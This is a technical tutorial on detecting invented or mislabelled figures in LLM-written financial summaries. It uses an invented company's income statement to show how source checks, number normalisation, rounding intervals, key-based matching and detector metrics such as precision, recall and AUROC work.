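# How to detect hallucinated numbers in generated text with source checks and confidence scores

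## What a hallucinated number is and how a check is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft earnings summaries, credit memos and research notes from documents that a user supplies. Some of the figures in those drafts have no basis in the documents. Researchers treat such figures as a form of hallucination, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. Numbers deserve separate treatment because an invented figure looks exactly like a real one, and because a program can compare a number with a table far more exactly than it can compare two sentences.

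An early public case dates from February 2023, when Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, asked it for "key takeaways" from the clothing company Gap's latest quarterly earnings release (Gordon, *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, 2023). The answer looked fine, and its errors drew no attention for days. Then Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, compared it with the release and published the mismatches in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), a post kept by the AI Incident Database.

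The release is public, so anyone can repeat the check. Gap Inc. (2022) reported net sales of $4.04 billion, up 2%, and comparable sales up 1%, and Bing got these figures right. It then gave 37.4% as the gross margin "adjusted for impairment charges", but that was the margin before the adjustment. The adjusted margin was 38.7%. Bing put the adjusted operating margin at 5.9% and adjusted earnings per share at $0.42, but Gap reported 3.9% and $0.71 (4.6% and $0.77 before adjustment). Neither of Bing's two figures appears anywhere in the release. Bing also said that Gap forecast full-year sales growth in the low double digits, an operating margin of about 7%, and earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 a share. Gap had forecast neither margin nor earnings, and it expected that fourth-quarter sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage. In a table comparing Gap with Lululemon, Bing gave Gap $1.4 billion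 in cash and $1.9 billion in inventory, according to *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*, a CNBC report that ran in the South Western Times. The true amounts were $679 million and $3.04 billion.

Brereton called the 5.9% "completely made up", but it may have come from a miscalculation. Gap's operating income of $186 million included a $53 million impairment charge and an $83 million gain on the sale of a building. Adding back the charge without subtracting the gain, then dividing by sales of $4,039 million, gives 5.9%. The earnings guidance may also have a real source. In May 2021, Gap Inc. (2021) forecast adjusted earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 a share for fiscal 2021, exactly the range Bing gave for the following year. Neither match is proof. The same 2021 release forecast an operating margin of about 6%, while Bing gave 7%, and nothing published shows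 how Bing arrived at its figures. The origin of an error still matters to anyone building a check, because a bad formula, a figure from the wrong year and an invented figure require different tests.

Human checkers also make mistakes. Brereton wrote that Gap's merchandise margin fell 480 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after adjustment, but 480 was the unadjusted fall. Bing's figure of 370 was correct for the adjusted fall.

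### Five kinds of wrong figure

A hallucinated number is a figure in generated text that the source neither states nor implies by correct calculation. The source is the document, table or database used to check the text. A figure is grounded when the source supports it for the same quantity, company, period and unit. Correct calculations count as support because much financial writing consists of derived figures, such as margins and growth rates, that the source may never state.

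The simplest error is an invented value. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a model that used a closing price of 18.40 when its data contained no such price. Models can also invent values systematically. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), Li and Liu trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on synthetic financial prose and had it summarise 240 texts. The share of summaries with a fabricated currency amount rose from 5.4% to 82.5%, and to 90.8% after further training on financial questions and arithmetic. The trained models had memorised phrases such as "operating cash flow of USD 1011 million" and inserted them into summaries of unrelated texts.

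A model can also copy a real value from the wrong row, period or company. This gets more likely as the source grows. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on US company filings. Accuracy fell when questions moved from one document to several years or several companies, partly because the models confused years and companies more often.

A number can have the right digits but the wrong scale or sign. *FAITH* (2025) gives the example of "$150" in place of "$150 million". In that study, Zhang, Fu and colleagues hid figures in annual reports and asked models to restore them from the surrounding tables and text. Correcting scale errors alone would have raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. Signs are easy to lose because accountants write negative numbers in brackets. Gap's operating cash flow for the first three quarters of fiscal 2022 was $(112) million,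 an outflow, and a summary that drops the brackets turns it into an inflow.

A calculation can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. In one *FAITH* test item, a fund bought 90% of a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied $62.1 million by 90% and got $55.9 million for the fund's stake. The fund had paid only $20.2 million, because a mortgage covered much of the price.

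The remaining error is a correct value with the wrong label, such as Bing's 37.4%. The company, quarter and unit all match, but the word "adjusted" is wrong. This error is hard to distinguish from a value taken from the wrong row. The label needs correcting if the writer meant the headline margin, but the number needs correcting if the writer meant the adjusted margin. The finished text often doesn't show which one the writer meant.

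Some quantitative claims contain no digits, such as Bing's "low double digits" and Li and Liu's example, "maintained stable debt levels". A check that starts by collecting numerals will miss both.

### Unsupported and false are different faults

The definition above is relative to a source, and many papers use the word differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces a drift in meaning, from output that is ungrounded in the input to output that is wrong about the world. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria out. For an answer *a* and a reference *R*:

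- By faithfulness, *a* is hallucinated if it contains any claim that *R* does not support.
- By factual correctness, *a* is hallucinated if it contains a claim that *R* contradicts, or a specific, checkable claim that is untrue.

Faithfulness and factual correctness give different results when an answer adds something true that the reference lacks. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then had seven judge models (models that assess other models' output) label the same answers. Many judges rejected correct answers when their instructions focused on faithfulness, and changing the instructions brought the labels closer to the human ones for most pairings of judge and answering model. So a detector can score poorly on a benchmark just because the labels measure something else. Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism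 to open-ended questions and accept that faithfulness is often the right target for text written from supplied documents.

A hallucinated number can still be correct. A company's cash-flow statement may contain the number that a model wrote, but if the user supplied only the income statement, the number is hallucinated. A model may also copy a misprint faithfully, which makes the number wrong but not hallucinated. Zhang and colleagues had to guard against sources that contradict themselves, such as a table with operating income of $500 million above a sentence that puts it at $500 thousand. A source check would pass either figure, depending on which passage it used, and verifying the source itself is a job for auditors.

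### A worked example

Alder plc is an invented company with the following income statement.

| $ million | FY2025 | FY2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 1,284.6 | 1,147.0 |
| Cost of sales | 783.6 | 722.6 |
| Gross profit | 501.0 | 424.4 |
| Operating income | 141.3 | 114.7 |
| Net income | 96.4 | 81.9 |

A model receives this table and a question about FY2025. It writes: "Revenue rose 12.0% to $1.28 billion. Gross margin was 41.2%, operating income $114.7 million, net income $96.4 billion and operating cash flow $138 million."

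The crudest check searches the table for each figure's string of digits and flags the figure if that string is absent.

| Figure in the text | Supported by the table | Fault | Literal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth 12.0% | 12.0% | none | absent: false alarm |
| Revenue $1.28 billion | $1,284.6 million | none | absent: false alarm |
| Gross margin 41.2% | 39.0% | wrong calculation | absent: caught |
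| Operating income $114.7 million | $141.3 million | FY2024 value | present: missed |
| Net income $96.4 billion | $96.4 million | wrong scale | present: missed |
| Operating cash flow $138 million | nothing | invented value | absent: caught |

The search wrongly rejects two correct figures: the growth rate, which is derived as (1,284.6 − 1,147.0) / 1,147.0, and $1.28 billion, which is rounded. A better check would accept the rounded figure by allowing a tolerance, the largest difference from the source value that it treats as rounding. The search also accepts a net income seventy-five times Alder's revenue, because "96.4" is in the table.

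### Scoring the check

A detector is any rule or model that marks figures as hallucinated. The literal search is a very bad detector by the standard measures.

Recall is the share of wrong figures that the detector flags: here 2 of 4, or 50%. The miss rate is the other 50%. Precision is the share of flagged figures that are wrong, again 2 of 4. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct figures that the detector flags, and it is 2 of 2, or 100%. (In many papers, Valjakka and colleagues' among them, the false-alarm rate appears as the false-positive rate and the miss rate as the false-negative rate.)

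Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on how many correct figures the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged figures that are incorrect, so it describes a reviewer's workload. The false-alarm rate is the share of all correct figures that are flagged.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The literal search has an F1 of 50%. A rule that flags every figure without checking any of them has a recall of 100%, a precision of 4 out of 6, and an F1 of 80%. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score for flagging everything.

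Many detectors return a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks figures across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random wrong figure a higher suspicion score than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector gives Alder's wrong figures scores of 0.90 (net income), 0.70 (gross margin), 0.60 (cash flow) and 0.15 (operating income), and the right ones 0.20 (growth) and 0.10 (revenue). Four wrong and two right figures make eight pairs. The detector orders seven correctly, failing only where growth scores higher than operating income, so its AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. The literal search, treated as a score of 1 or 0, has an AUROC of 0.25, which is worse than guessing.

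AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can rank well even if its scores are badly calibrated. If the scores are well calibrated, a score of 90% means right nine times in ten.

The base rate is the share of all figures that are wrong before any check. In Alder's summary it is 4 of 6, or 67%, which no usable system would approach. Recall and the false-alarm rate need not change with it, but precision must. For recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

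precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has 95% precision at Alder's base rate. On 1,000 figures of which 20 are wrong, the same detector flags 18 of the wrong ones and 98 of the 980 correct ones, so its precision drops to 16% and a reviewer reads about five false alarms for each real error. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, isn't useful at this base rate because a detector that never flags anything scores 98%.

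Hallucination rates vary widely between test sets. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, the human-labelled rate was 72.3% on one question set and 30.3% on another, with the same three models answering both. A precision or F1 score measured on one set would not apply to the other, let alone to a bank's own reports.

The score depends just as much on the unit being counted. Valjakka and colleagues label whole answers, so a single wrong detail makes the entire answer count as wrong. Scored that way, the literal search is right about Alder's summary because it flagged an answer that contains errors, and its recall here is 100%. But an editor who corrected only the flagged figures would change two correct ones and publish an incorrect net income of $96.4 billion.

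### Where evidence about a figure comes from

A language model writes a number as it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a fragment of text; a figure such as 114.7 may take three tokens, "114", "." and "7". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole figure is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that after "operating income $" the model gives "141" a probability of 0.55 and "114" a probability of 0.40. Both tokens begin figures in the right row of Alder's table, but "114" belongs to the wrong year, so sampling will produce the wrong year's figure in two runs out of five. After "114", the model will almost certainly write ".7", because the table contains 114.7. The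 model does not look up a cell or perform a division as a separate step unless the system uses a calculator or a database for the task.

A detector can check a figure against the source by matching it to a line of the table, recomputing it, or having a judge model read both texts. It can also use the generating model's own uncertainty, such as the 0.40 on "114", to produce a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the figure is right.

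Alansari and Luqman note that methods that retrieve outside evidence are extremely sensitive to its quality, while methods based on uncertainty often fail when the model is confident in a wrong answer. The operating cash flow of $1,011 million that Li and Liu's models had memorised is probably a confident error, because models tend to assign high probability to phrases repeated often in training. Even the literal search would flag that figure in a summary of Alder's table.

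## Finding the figures in a text and putting them in comparable form

The literal search failed on Alder's summary because it compared strings of digits instead of amounts. To compare amounts, a program first has to normalise every figure in the summary and the source, which means converting each one to a record with a value, a currency or other unit, a sign, a period, and an interval that allows for rounding.

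Researchers were checking quantities in machine-written summaries before chatbots became common. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, built HERMAN, a system that learned to recognise dates, numbers and sums of money in a summary and verify them against the original text. It ranked candidate summaries higher when the original supported their quantities. *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (2022) found that the leading summarisation models of the time represented the quantities in their input poorly, and suggested that this was an important source of invented quantities.

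### Finding the numbers

The first step is to list every numeral and number word. A regular expression, a pattern that matches strings of a given shape, will find most numerals, including those with commas, a decimal point, a currency sign in front, or "%" or "million" behind. Finding number words such as "forty-two" and "half" requires a dictionary.

*CQE* (Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues, 2023) describes an extractor that goes beyond pattern matching by parsing the grammar of each sentence. It applies 61 rules to find a value, its unit and any word that modifies it ("about", "more than", "fell"). A separate step then looks for what the value measures. The paper compares the extractor with three existing tools and GPT-3 on 590 sentences from news articles, containing 904 quantities.

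| Extractor | F1, value alone | F1, value and unit |
|---|---:|---:|
| CQE | 92.0% | 85.6% |
| Quantulum3 | 73.0% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3 | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| Recognizers-Text | 69.1% | 34.2% |
| Illinois Quantifier | 57.3% | 37.1% |

The two people who labelled the sentences agreed on every value, so the task is easy for a human reader. Units caused most of the problems. Quantulum3 read "0.1 percent at 5884" as a quantity in percent per ampere-turn, and GPT-3 often mistook "billion" for a unit. GPT-3 also returned values that were not numbers. A current language model would probably do much better, but anyone using one as an extractor should still require it to give each figure's position in the text, so that a simple program can confirm the figure is there.

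If the extractor misses a figure in the summary, that figure is never checked. If it misses a figure in the source, a correct figure in the summary can be wrongly flagged as hallucinated.

Many numerals are not quantities. Almasian and colleagues drop dates and phone numbers with regular expressions, then use further rules to remove names such as "S&P 500". Financial reports also contain page numbers, "Note 14", "Form 10-K" and "IFRS 16". If these stay in the source list, a wrong figure may match one of them. The "2025" in "FY2025" gives the period of the amounts around it, so the program should move it to the period field rather than discard it. A wrong date can also be an error itself.

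### Attaching the unit, scale, sign and period

A number usually has its unit beside it, but in "German DAX fell 0.4 pc, while the CAC40 in France gained 0.1", the 0.1 has none. Almasian and colleagues take the unit from the neighbouring clause if the two clauses have a similar structure. Short symbols are often ambiguous. For example, "pound" may be a weight or a currency, and "m" may mean metres or million.

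In a table, the unit and scale usually appear in a header. Alder's "1,284.6" means $1,284.6 million only because the top-left cell contains "$ million". Headers can also include exceptions, such as "in millions, except per share amounts". A program that ignores this exception will turn Gap's adjusted earnings of $0.71 a share into $710,000.

A program that ignores the header may fail to recognize that a document contains amounts at all. Li and Liu suggest checking for absolute amounts by searching for a dollar sign followed by digits, or digits followed by "million", "billion" or "USD". Alder's income statement contains neither, so this check would classify it as having no absolute amounts.

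Number formats vary by country, so 1,284.6 is written 1.284,6 in a German report. XBRL International maintains XBRL, a format in which companies file accounts with a machine-readable tag on each figure. Its *XII Transformation Registry 2* lists standard conversions for both number forms and for the dash that accountants print in place of zero. XBRL International explains that in the version people can read as a web page, a tag also contains a scale factor, which lets software convert a displayed "10 million" into the full number.

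A program should read Gap's operating cash flow of "(112)" as −112, but brackets sometimes mean only that a line is a deduction. Some companies print "Cost of sales (783.6)" where Alder prints 783.6, and a program that reads those brackets as a minus sign will reject a summary that correctly gives the cost as $783.6 million. In tagged filings, according to XBRL US, the American body for the XBRL tagging format, most items should have positive values even where the page shows brackets, because the item's definition already gives the direction. The SEC, the American market regulator, found many values that filers had wrongly entered as negative (*Staff Observations From Review of Interactive Data Financial Statements*, 2010). A workable rule is to compare only the size when the item's name fixes its direction, as "cost" does, and to compare the sign as well for items that can be positive or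 negative, such as net income.

Verbs can also reverse a sign. "Revenue fell 12.0%" has to become −12.0%, or it will match Alder's growth of 12.0%.

A change in a percentage can be written in three ways that are easy to confuse. Alder's gross margin rose from 37.0% to 39.0%, which is a rise of 2.0 percentage points, 200 basis points, or 5.4% of the earlier margin. The program can divide basis points by 100 to get percentage points, but it must store relative changes as a separate unit. A reviewer should see a sentence like "Gross margin rose 2%", because the writer probably means percentage points and the sentence is false if read literally.

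The program takes the period from a column heading or from words such as "last year", which it has to resolve using the document's date. The matching step checks whether the period is the right one.

### Errors in the source data

Normalisation can go wrong because the source itself contains errors. Tagged data state the scale and sign explicitly, but people make mistakes when they enter them. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a company whose public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was $800 million on the page and $8 billion in the tagged data. A later SEC staff notice, which XBRL US (2025) reproduces, mentions a float of $78 million on the page and $78 in the tags. A program that reads tagged data should therefore compare them with the displayed figures first. When two numbers have the same digits and differ by an exact power of ten,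 the scale is probably wrong, as in these filings and Alder's $96.4 billion.

Extracting text from PDF files also introduces errors. Maiya, Visser and Wan (2015) noted in *Mining Measured Information from Text* that the extracted characters are often inconsistent, and that tables, headers and figures can leave what look like random sequences of numbers and letters. A superscript footnote mark can join the number before it, so that 1,284.6 with a reference to note 2 becomes 1,284.62.

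Scanned pages are worse because a misread digit still leaves a well-formed number. Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, had GPT-4o read 3,000 scanned or photographed Swedish receipts and compared five fields from each with the correct entries. They counted 644 mistakes in 15,000 comparisons. In 403 of the mistakes, the model had found the right item but copied it slightly wrong, for example by reading 8 as 3. The same type of error would apply to a scanned annual report, but the rate would not, because some of the fields were shop names, many of the receipts were wrinkled, and newer models probably read better. If Alder's revenue were misread from a scan as 1,234.6, the check would wrongly flag the correct "$1.28 billion". Subtraction exposes the misreading, since 1,234.6 less cost of sales of 783.6 is 451.0, and the table gives gross profit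 as 501.0.

### From written digits to an interval

A rounded figure stands for every value that rounds to it. "$1.28 billion" has its last digit in the tens of millions, so it covers everything within five million on either side: 1,275 to 1,285 million. XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2022) gives the general formula. For a value *v* with *d* decimal places, the interval is

[*v* − 0.5 × 10^(−*d*), *v* + 0.5 × 10^(−*d*)].

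For figures rounded to tens of millions, *d* is −7. The standard is for checking whether the lines of a company's accounts add up. Its predecessor ignored precision and, as XBRL International explains, raised warnings about totals that differed from the sum of their parts only because of rounding.

The interval includes both endpoints, so a true value of 5,500 passes whether a company reporting in thousands gives it as 5,000 or 6,000. This makes the check slightly lax, but it works without knowing how the writer rounds exact halves. Some writers cut digits off instead of rounding, so their "$1.28 billion" means at least $1,280 million and less than $1,290 million. A source value of $1,288 million would pass under truncation but fail under rounding, so the program has to apply one convention throughout.

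The source value is rounded too. Alder's 1,284.6 stands for anything from 1,284.55 to 1,284.65. The XBRL standard treats two numbers as consistent if their intervals overlap, which is right for verifying financial accounts but too lenient for detecting hallucinations. Suppose a source gives only "$1.3 billion" and a summary gives "$1.284 billion". The intervals overlap, but the model has invented two digits. A hallucination check must therefore also require that the summary be no more precise than the source.

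Final zeros are ambiguous because they don't show how far the writer rounded. Suppose a summary puts Alder's gross profit at "$500 million" and the table has 501.0. If the program assumes rounding to the nearest million, it accepts only 499.5 to 500.5 and flags the figure. If it assumes rounding to the nearest ten million, it accepts 495 to 505 and the figure passes. Tagged data avoid this problem by recording precision separately from scale, and XBRL US (2011) told filers not to confuse the two. For ordinary prose, the program needs a default rounding assumption, and figures whose result depends on that default are good candidates for human review.

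Words such as "about" justify a wider tolerance when comparing a number with its source. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes a system in which the model attaches a data record's identifier to each number it writes, and the display software marks the number as verified only if it agrees with the record. The software can accept exact values, rounded values and scale aliases such as "K" for thousand. It applies a wider tolerance only where the text contains a qualifier.

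Each application sets its own rules for comparing figures. Solatorio first gives 6% as an example of a wrong answer when Philippine growth was 5.7%, then accepts 6 under a rule that rounds both numbers to whole numbers before comparing them. That rule would also accept 5.6%. A stricter rule treats each written figure as the range of values that round to it. "6%" then covers 5.5% to 6.5% and passes, while "6.0%" and "5.6%" fail.

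A flat percentage tolerance is simpler but worse. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, extract quantities with patterns and a language tool that tags named items, then accept any value within 5% of one in the source. This rule would accept Bing's figure of 37.4% for gross margin, although the true adjusted figure is 38.7%. It would also reject "$0.1 billion", a crude but correct rounding of Alder's operating income of $141.3 million.

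Katwe and colleagues' quantity score had a correlation of only 0.08 with human ratings of factual consistency across summaries. The tolerance may not be the cause, because the score also depends on which quantities a human-written summary included, and 81.6% of the 1,600 rated summaries had the top rating, which left little variation to detect. Their "financial" test texts were news articles rather than company filings.

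Ranges and bounds need their own rules. "Between $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion" is right if the source value lies inside the range. In a forecast range, such as Gap's guidance of $1.60 to $1.75 a share, each end must match the source because the company stated both. "More than $1.2 billion" is true of Alder's revenue, but so is "more than $500 million", which a careful writer would not use. The program can require the true value to lie within one rounding step above the bound, here between $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion. Some claims have no numeral to convert, such as "doubled", which must be checked by calculation. Katwe and colleagues list it among the cases their method cannot verify.

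### Alder's summary after normalisation

The improved check converts each figure in the summary and looks for any value in Alder's table that has the same unit and falls inside the interval.

| Figure in the text | Interval | Match in the table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth 12.0% | 11.95% to 12.05% | none | false alarm |
| Revenue $1.28 billion | $1,275 to $1,285 million | 1,284.6 | passes correctly |
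| Gross margin 41.2% | 41.15% to 41.25% | none | caught |
| Operating income $114.7 million | $114.65 to $114.75 million | 114.7 (FY2024) | missed |
| Net income $96.4 billion | $96,350 to $96,450 million | none | caught |
| Operating cash flow $138 million | $137.5 to $138.5 million | none | caught |

Recall rises from 50% to 75%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 100% to 50%. Precision and F1 are both 75%, but flagging every figure would give a higher F1 of 80%. The check flagged the incorrect gross margin only because the table contains no percentages, so it would have flagged the correct 39.0% too.

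Operating income still passes because the check accepts a match anywhere in the table. Coarser rounding makes such accidental matches more likely. "$0.1 billion" covers $50 million to $150 million and would match four of the table's ten values.

### Amounts that a model inserts whatever the input

In their study of Mistral-7B, Li and Liu also tested what happens when the source has no figure to match. They compared the original model with a version trained on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing tasks and another trained on the same kind of examples plus 500 financial questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. The models summarised 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from company filings. Half the texts contained no absolute amounts, though some of these had percentages.

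They sorted errors into three levels by how hard they are to detect. Level 1 is an invented amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". Level 2 is a bare amount, such as "3.3 billion". Level 3 covers unsupported percentages and claims without an amount, such as "maintained stable debt levels". The table gives the share of summaries that their automatic detector flagged at each level.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
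|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Trained on writing, questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper reports some of these numbers inconsistently. Its abstract gives the last model's result at level 1 as 98%, but the tables give 90.8% (218 of 240 summaries). The original model's rate appears as 5.4%, 5.8%, and 15 of 240 (6.3%).

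Any currency amount in a summary of a text without absolute amounts must be invented, so these texts provide the clearest evidence. The detector flagged 0.8% of the original model's summaries of these texts, 96.7% of the summaries by the model trained on financial writing, and 90.0% of those by the model with all the training.

Some memorised amounts appeared often. "USD 3.3 billion" was in 37% of the summaries by the model trained on writing, and "USD 1011 million" was in half of those by the model with all the training. Neither appeared in any summary by the original model. One source text, from a filing by the chip company Nvidia, gave a 142% rise in data centre revenue but no amounts. Both trained models' summaries of it gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, with growth of 13% in one and 11% in the other. "USD 138 million", the same amount as Alder's invented cash flow, appeared in 18% and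 27% of the two trained models' summaries.

Li and Liu argue that practice with numbers made the problem worse. Training only on calculations did improve the model's arithmetic. That version got 32% of 50 test problems right to within 1%, while the original model got none. To rule out the amount of training as the cause, they also trained a model on 3,500 writing examples, and its level 1 rate was 64.6%. However, that model often repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left less room for invented amounts. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the calculations from that of the financial questions, because the last model received both.

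An easy test for repeated amounts is to summarise many unrelated documents and look for figures that recur. Li and Liu recommend further investigation if a figure appears in more than 10% of outputs regardless of the input. But a list of known amounts is not enough by itself. Of the last model's 33 summaries that contained none of the listed phrases, 16 still had a level 1 error. A list would also block a correct summary of a company whose cash flow really was $138 million. Comparing figures with the source avoids both problems.

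### How often the detector was wrong

Two people independently labelled summaries of 50 of the texts, and Li and Liu compared the detector with the labels on which both agreed.

| Level | Summaries compared | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: amounts with a currency | 142 | 13.0% | 1.1% |
| 2: bare amounts | 126 | 3.8% | 46.6% |
| 3: claims without amounts | 110 | 12.0% | 45.7% |

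Leaving out the summaries on which people disagreed probably removed the hardest cases, so the true error rates may be higher.

At level 1, six of the seven false alarms were amounts that the original model had copied correctly from company filings. The detector flagged them because of their form, "$X million". In the main results, 15 level 1 errors were counted against the original model, but 14 of them came from filings that contained amounts, and Li and Liu found by manual inspection that these were false alarms. The original model may therefore have invented a currency amount only once in 240 summaries.

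Of the 34 misses at level 2, 32 came from texts without absolute amounts, where people had marked bare amounts such as "3.3 billion" as invented and the detector had not. The detector seems to have applied the level 2 rule only to the other half of the texts, where it usually counted "USD 3.3 billion" at both levels. On texts without amounts, it reported a level 2 rate of exactly zero for every model, including models that wrote an invented currency amount in nearly every summary. Many of the missed amounts were probably parts of currency amounts that it had already flagged at level 1, so the 46.6% does not show that bare amounts are hard to find. A program that extracts "3.3 billion" once, with or without its currency, and compares it with the source would not have this problem.

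Level 3 is difficult because a claim can be faithful to the source without using the same words. The detector looked for words such as "increased" or "stable" and accepted a claim if the same word appeared in the source. Eight of the nine false alarms were faithful paraphrases by the original model. The human labellers also agreed least often at this level.

All these results come from variants of one small model from 2023, with largely synthetic training data, so they cannot show how often a large current model invents amounts. The false alarms at level 1 depend much less on the model, because a detector that reacts to the form of an amount will flag a correct "$78 million" no matter who or what wrote it.

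## Matching each figure to the right line, period and company

The improved check on Alder's summary still passed an operating income from the wrong year, because it accepted a match anywhere in the table. Under that rule, false matches become more likely as the source gets longer. Suppose a filing contains 40 distinct percentages with one decimal place, all between 0.0 and 50.0. That range has 501 possible values, so a percentage invented at random from it has a 40/501, or about 8%, chance of matching one in the filing. If the filing contains 200 distinct percentages, the chance is about 40%.

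Invented numbers are not spread evenly, which usually makes chance matches more likely. If 30 of the 40 percentages are below 10.0, where only 100 values exist, an invented growth rate in that range will match 30% of the time. The risk also grows with the number of inventions. If a text contains five invented percentages, each with an 8% chance of matching, at least one will pass 34% of the time. Long amounts are much less likely to match by chance. There are 90,000 values with one decimal place between 1,000.0 and 9,999.9, so even if a filing contained 500 of them, a random invention in that range would match only 0.6% of the time.

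A figure copied from the wrong row or year always matches the source, however many digits it has. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They gave three models 540 questions about US filings and scored each number in the answers, first on whether its digits and arithmetic matched the cited passage, then on whether it referred to what the answer claimed. When asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of one member firm, while the group held 2,854,645.

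| Model | Digits and arithmetic match | Match, but refer to something else | Such errors as a share of all failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 6.2% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 5.3% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 14.9% | 68% |

The shares in the last column are high partly because Zhu and colleagues counted wrong results from correct arithmetic as numbers that refer to something else. Without those cases, the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%. Most of the errors came from investment managers' reports of their shareholdings. On ordinary financial statements, only 1.8%, 0.7% and 5.4% of the three models' numbers matched the source but referred to something else.

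### Looking a figure up by its full key

A stricter check records five fields for every figure: company, measure, period, unit and value. The program uses the first four to look up the value in the source, then compares it with the value in the text. If the program searched for the value first, it would find 114.7 in Alder's table and accept it even if the summary had labelled it wrongly. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a system that follows this order to check answers against company filings. For most figures, the system chooses the line of the accounts without using the number the model extracted, and the filed number overrides the extracted one.

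The program often has to infer part of the key from outside the sentence. In "operating income $114.7 million", the measure and unit are next to the number, but the company and year don't appear anywhere in Alder's summary. Both come from the question, which was about FY2025. In a longer text, the program carries the last company and period forward until a new one appears. It also has to recognise comparisons. In "operating income was $141.3 million, up from $114.7 million", the second figure belongs to the previous year, and a program that misses "up from" will flag a correct sentence.

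A language model can match figures to the right line, period and company, but its output needs checking. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to record each number's period, unit, company and accounting basis, along with a quotation from the source. A program then discards any quotation that is not in the source or does not contain the number. Guan and colleagues point out that this stops the model from inventing evidence, but the period or unit attached to a genuine quotation may still be wrong.

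In a table, the key comes from the row and column headings, which often have several levels. ExxonMobil's 2024 annual report has a row labelled only "Total", with 4,955 under December 31, 2024. To identify that figure, the program must add the name of the table, which lists notes and loans payable, to the label. Indented rows also need the headings above them, since "Other" can appear under both assets and liabilities. In a quarterly report, the "three months ended" and "nine months ended" columns may have the same closing date, so the period field needs both a start and an end date. The company field may also have to specify a part of the company, such as a segment or, in the Point72 case, one member of a group.

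Applied to Alder's summary, the full key gives these results.

| Figure in the text | Value under the same key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth 12.0% | none | undecided: needs recalculation |
| Revenue $1.28 billion | $1,284.6 million | passes correctly |
| Gross margin 41.2% | none | undecided: needs recalculation |
| Operating income $114.7 million | $141.3 million | caught |
| Net income $96.4 billion | $96.4 million | caught |
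| Operating cash flow $138 million | none | caught |

The check now catches three of the four wrong figures with no false alarms. The growth rate and gross margin remain undecided because their names identify them as derived figures. Once a figure has failed, a search by value is useful because it can show the reviewer that 114.7 is the FY2024 operating income, which makes the correction obvious.

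The key also removes most accidental matches. "$0.1 billion" was close enough to match four of the table's ten values, but with the key it is compared only with Alder's operating income for FY2025.

The check can make mistakes when it builds the keys. Zhu and colleagues' first scoring program marked only 70.8% of Claude's numbers as referring to the right thing. After they corrected the program, the same answers scored 93.8%. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample from all three models and found that about one in five of the remaining wrong-reference flags was a false alarm, and about one in twenty of the numbers that had passed was wrong.

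### When the source has two genuine figures

Companies use different names for the same measure. A summary may say "sales" or "turnover" where the table says "revenue", so the program needs a list of synonyms. Hall and colleagues' list covers 126 financial concepts. When neither the list nor the filing's structure identifies the match, their program compares words. It looks for standard names that contain every word of the row's label and chooses the one with the fewest extra words.

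Loose matching is risky because similar names can refer to different amounts. ExxonMobil's debt due within one year was $4,955 million at the end of 2024, which included $63 million of bank loans, while its *long-term* debt due within one year was $4,892 million. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, both Claude and GPT-6 Astra gave the smaller number when the question asked for the larger. Of the errors in which a matching number referred to something else, 64% came from confusing one measure with another and 13% from confusing periods.

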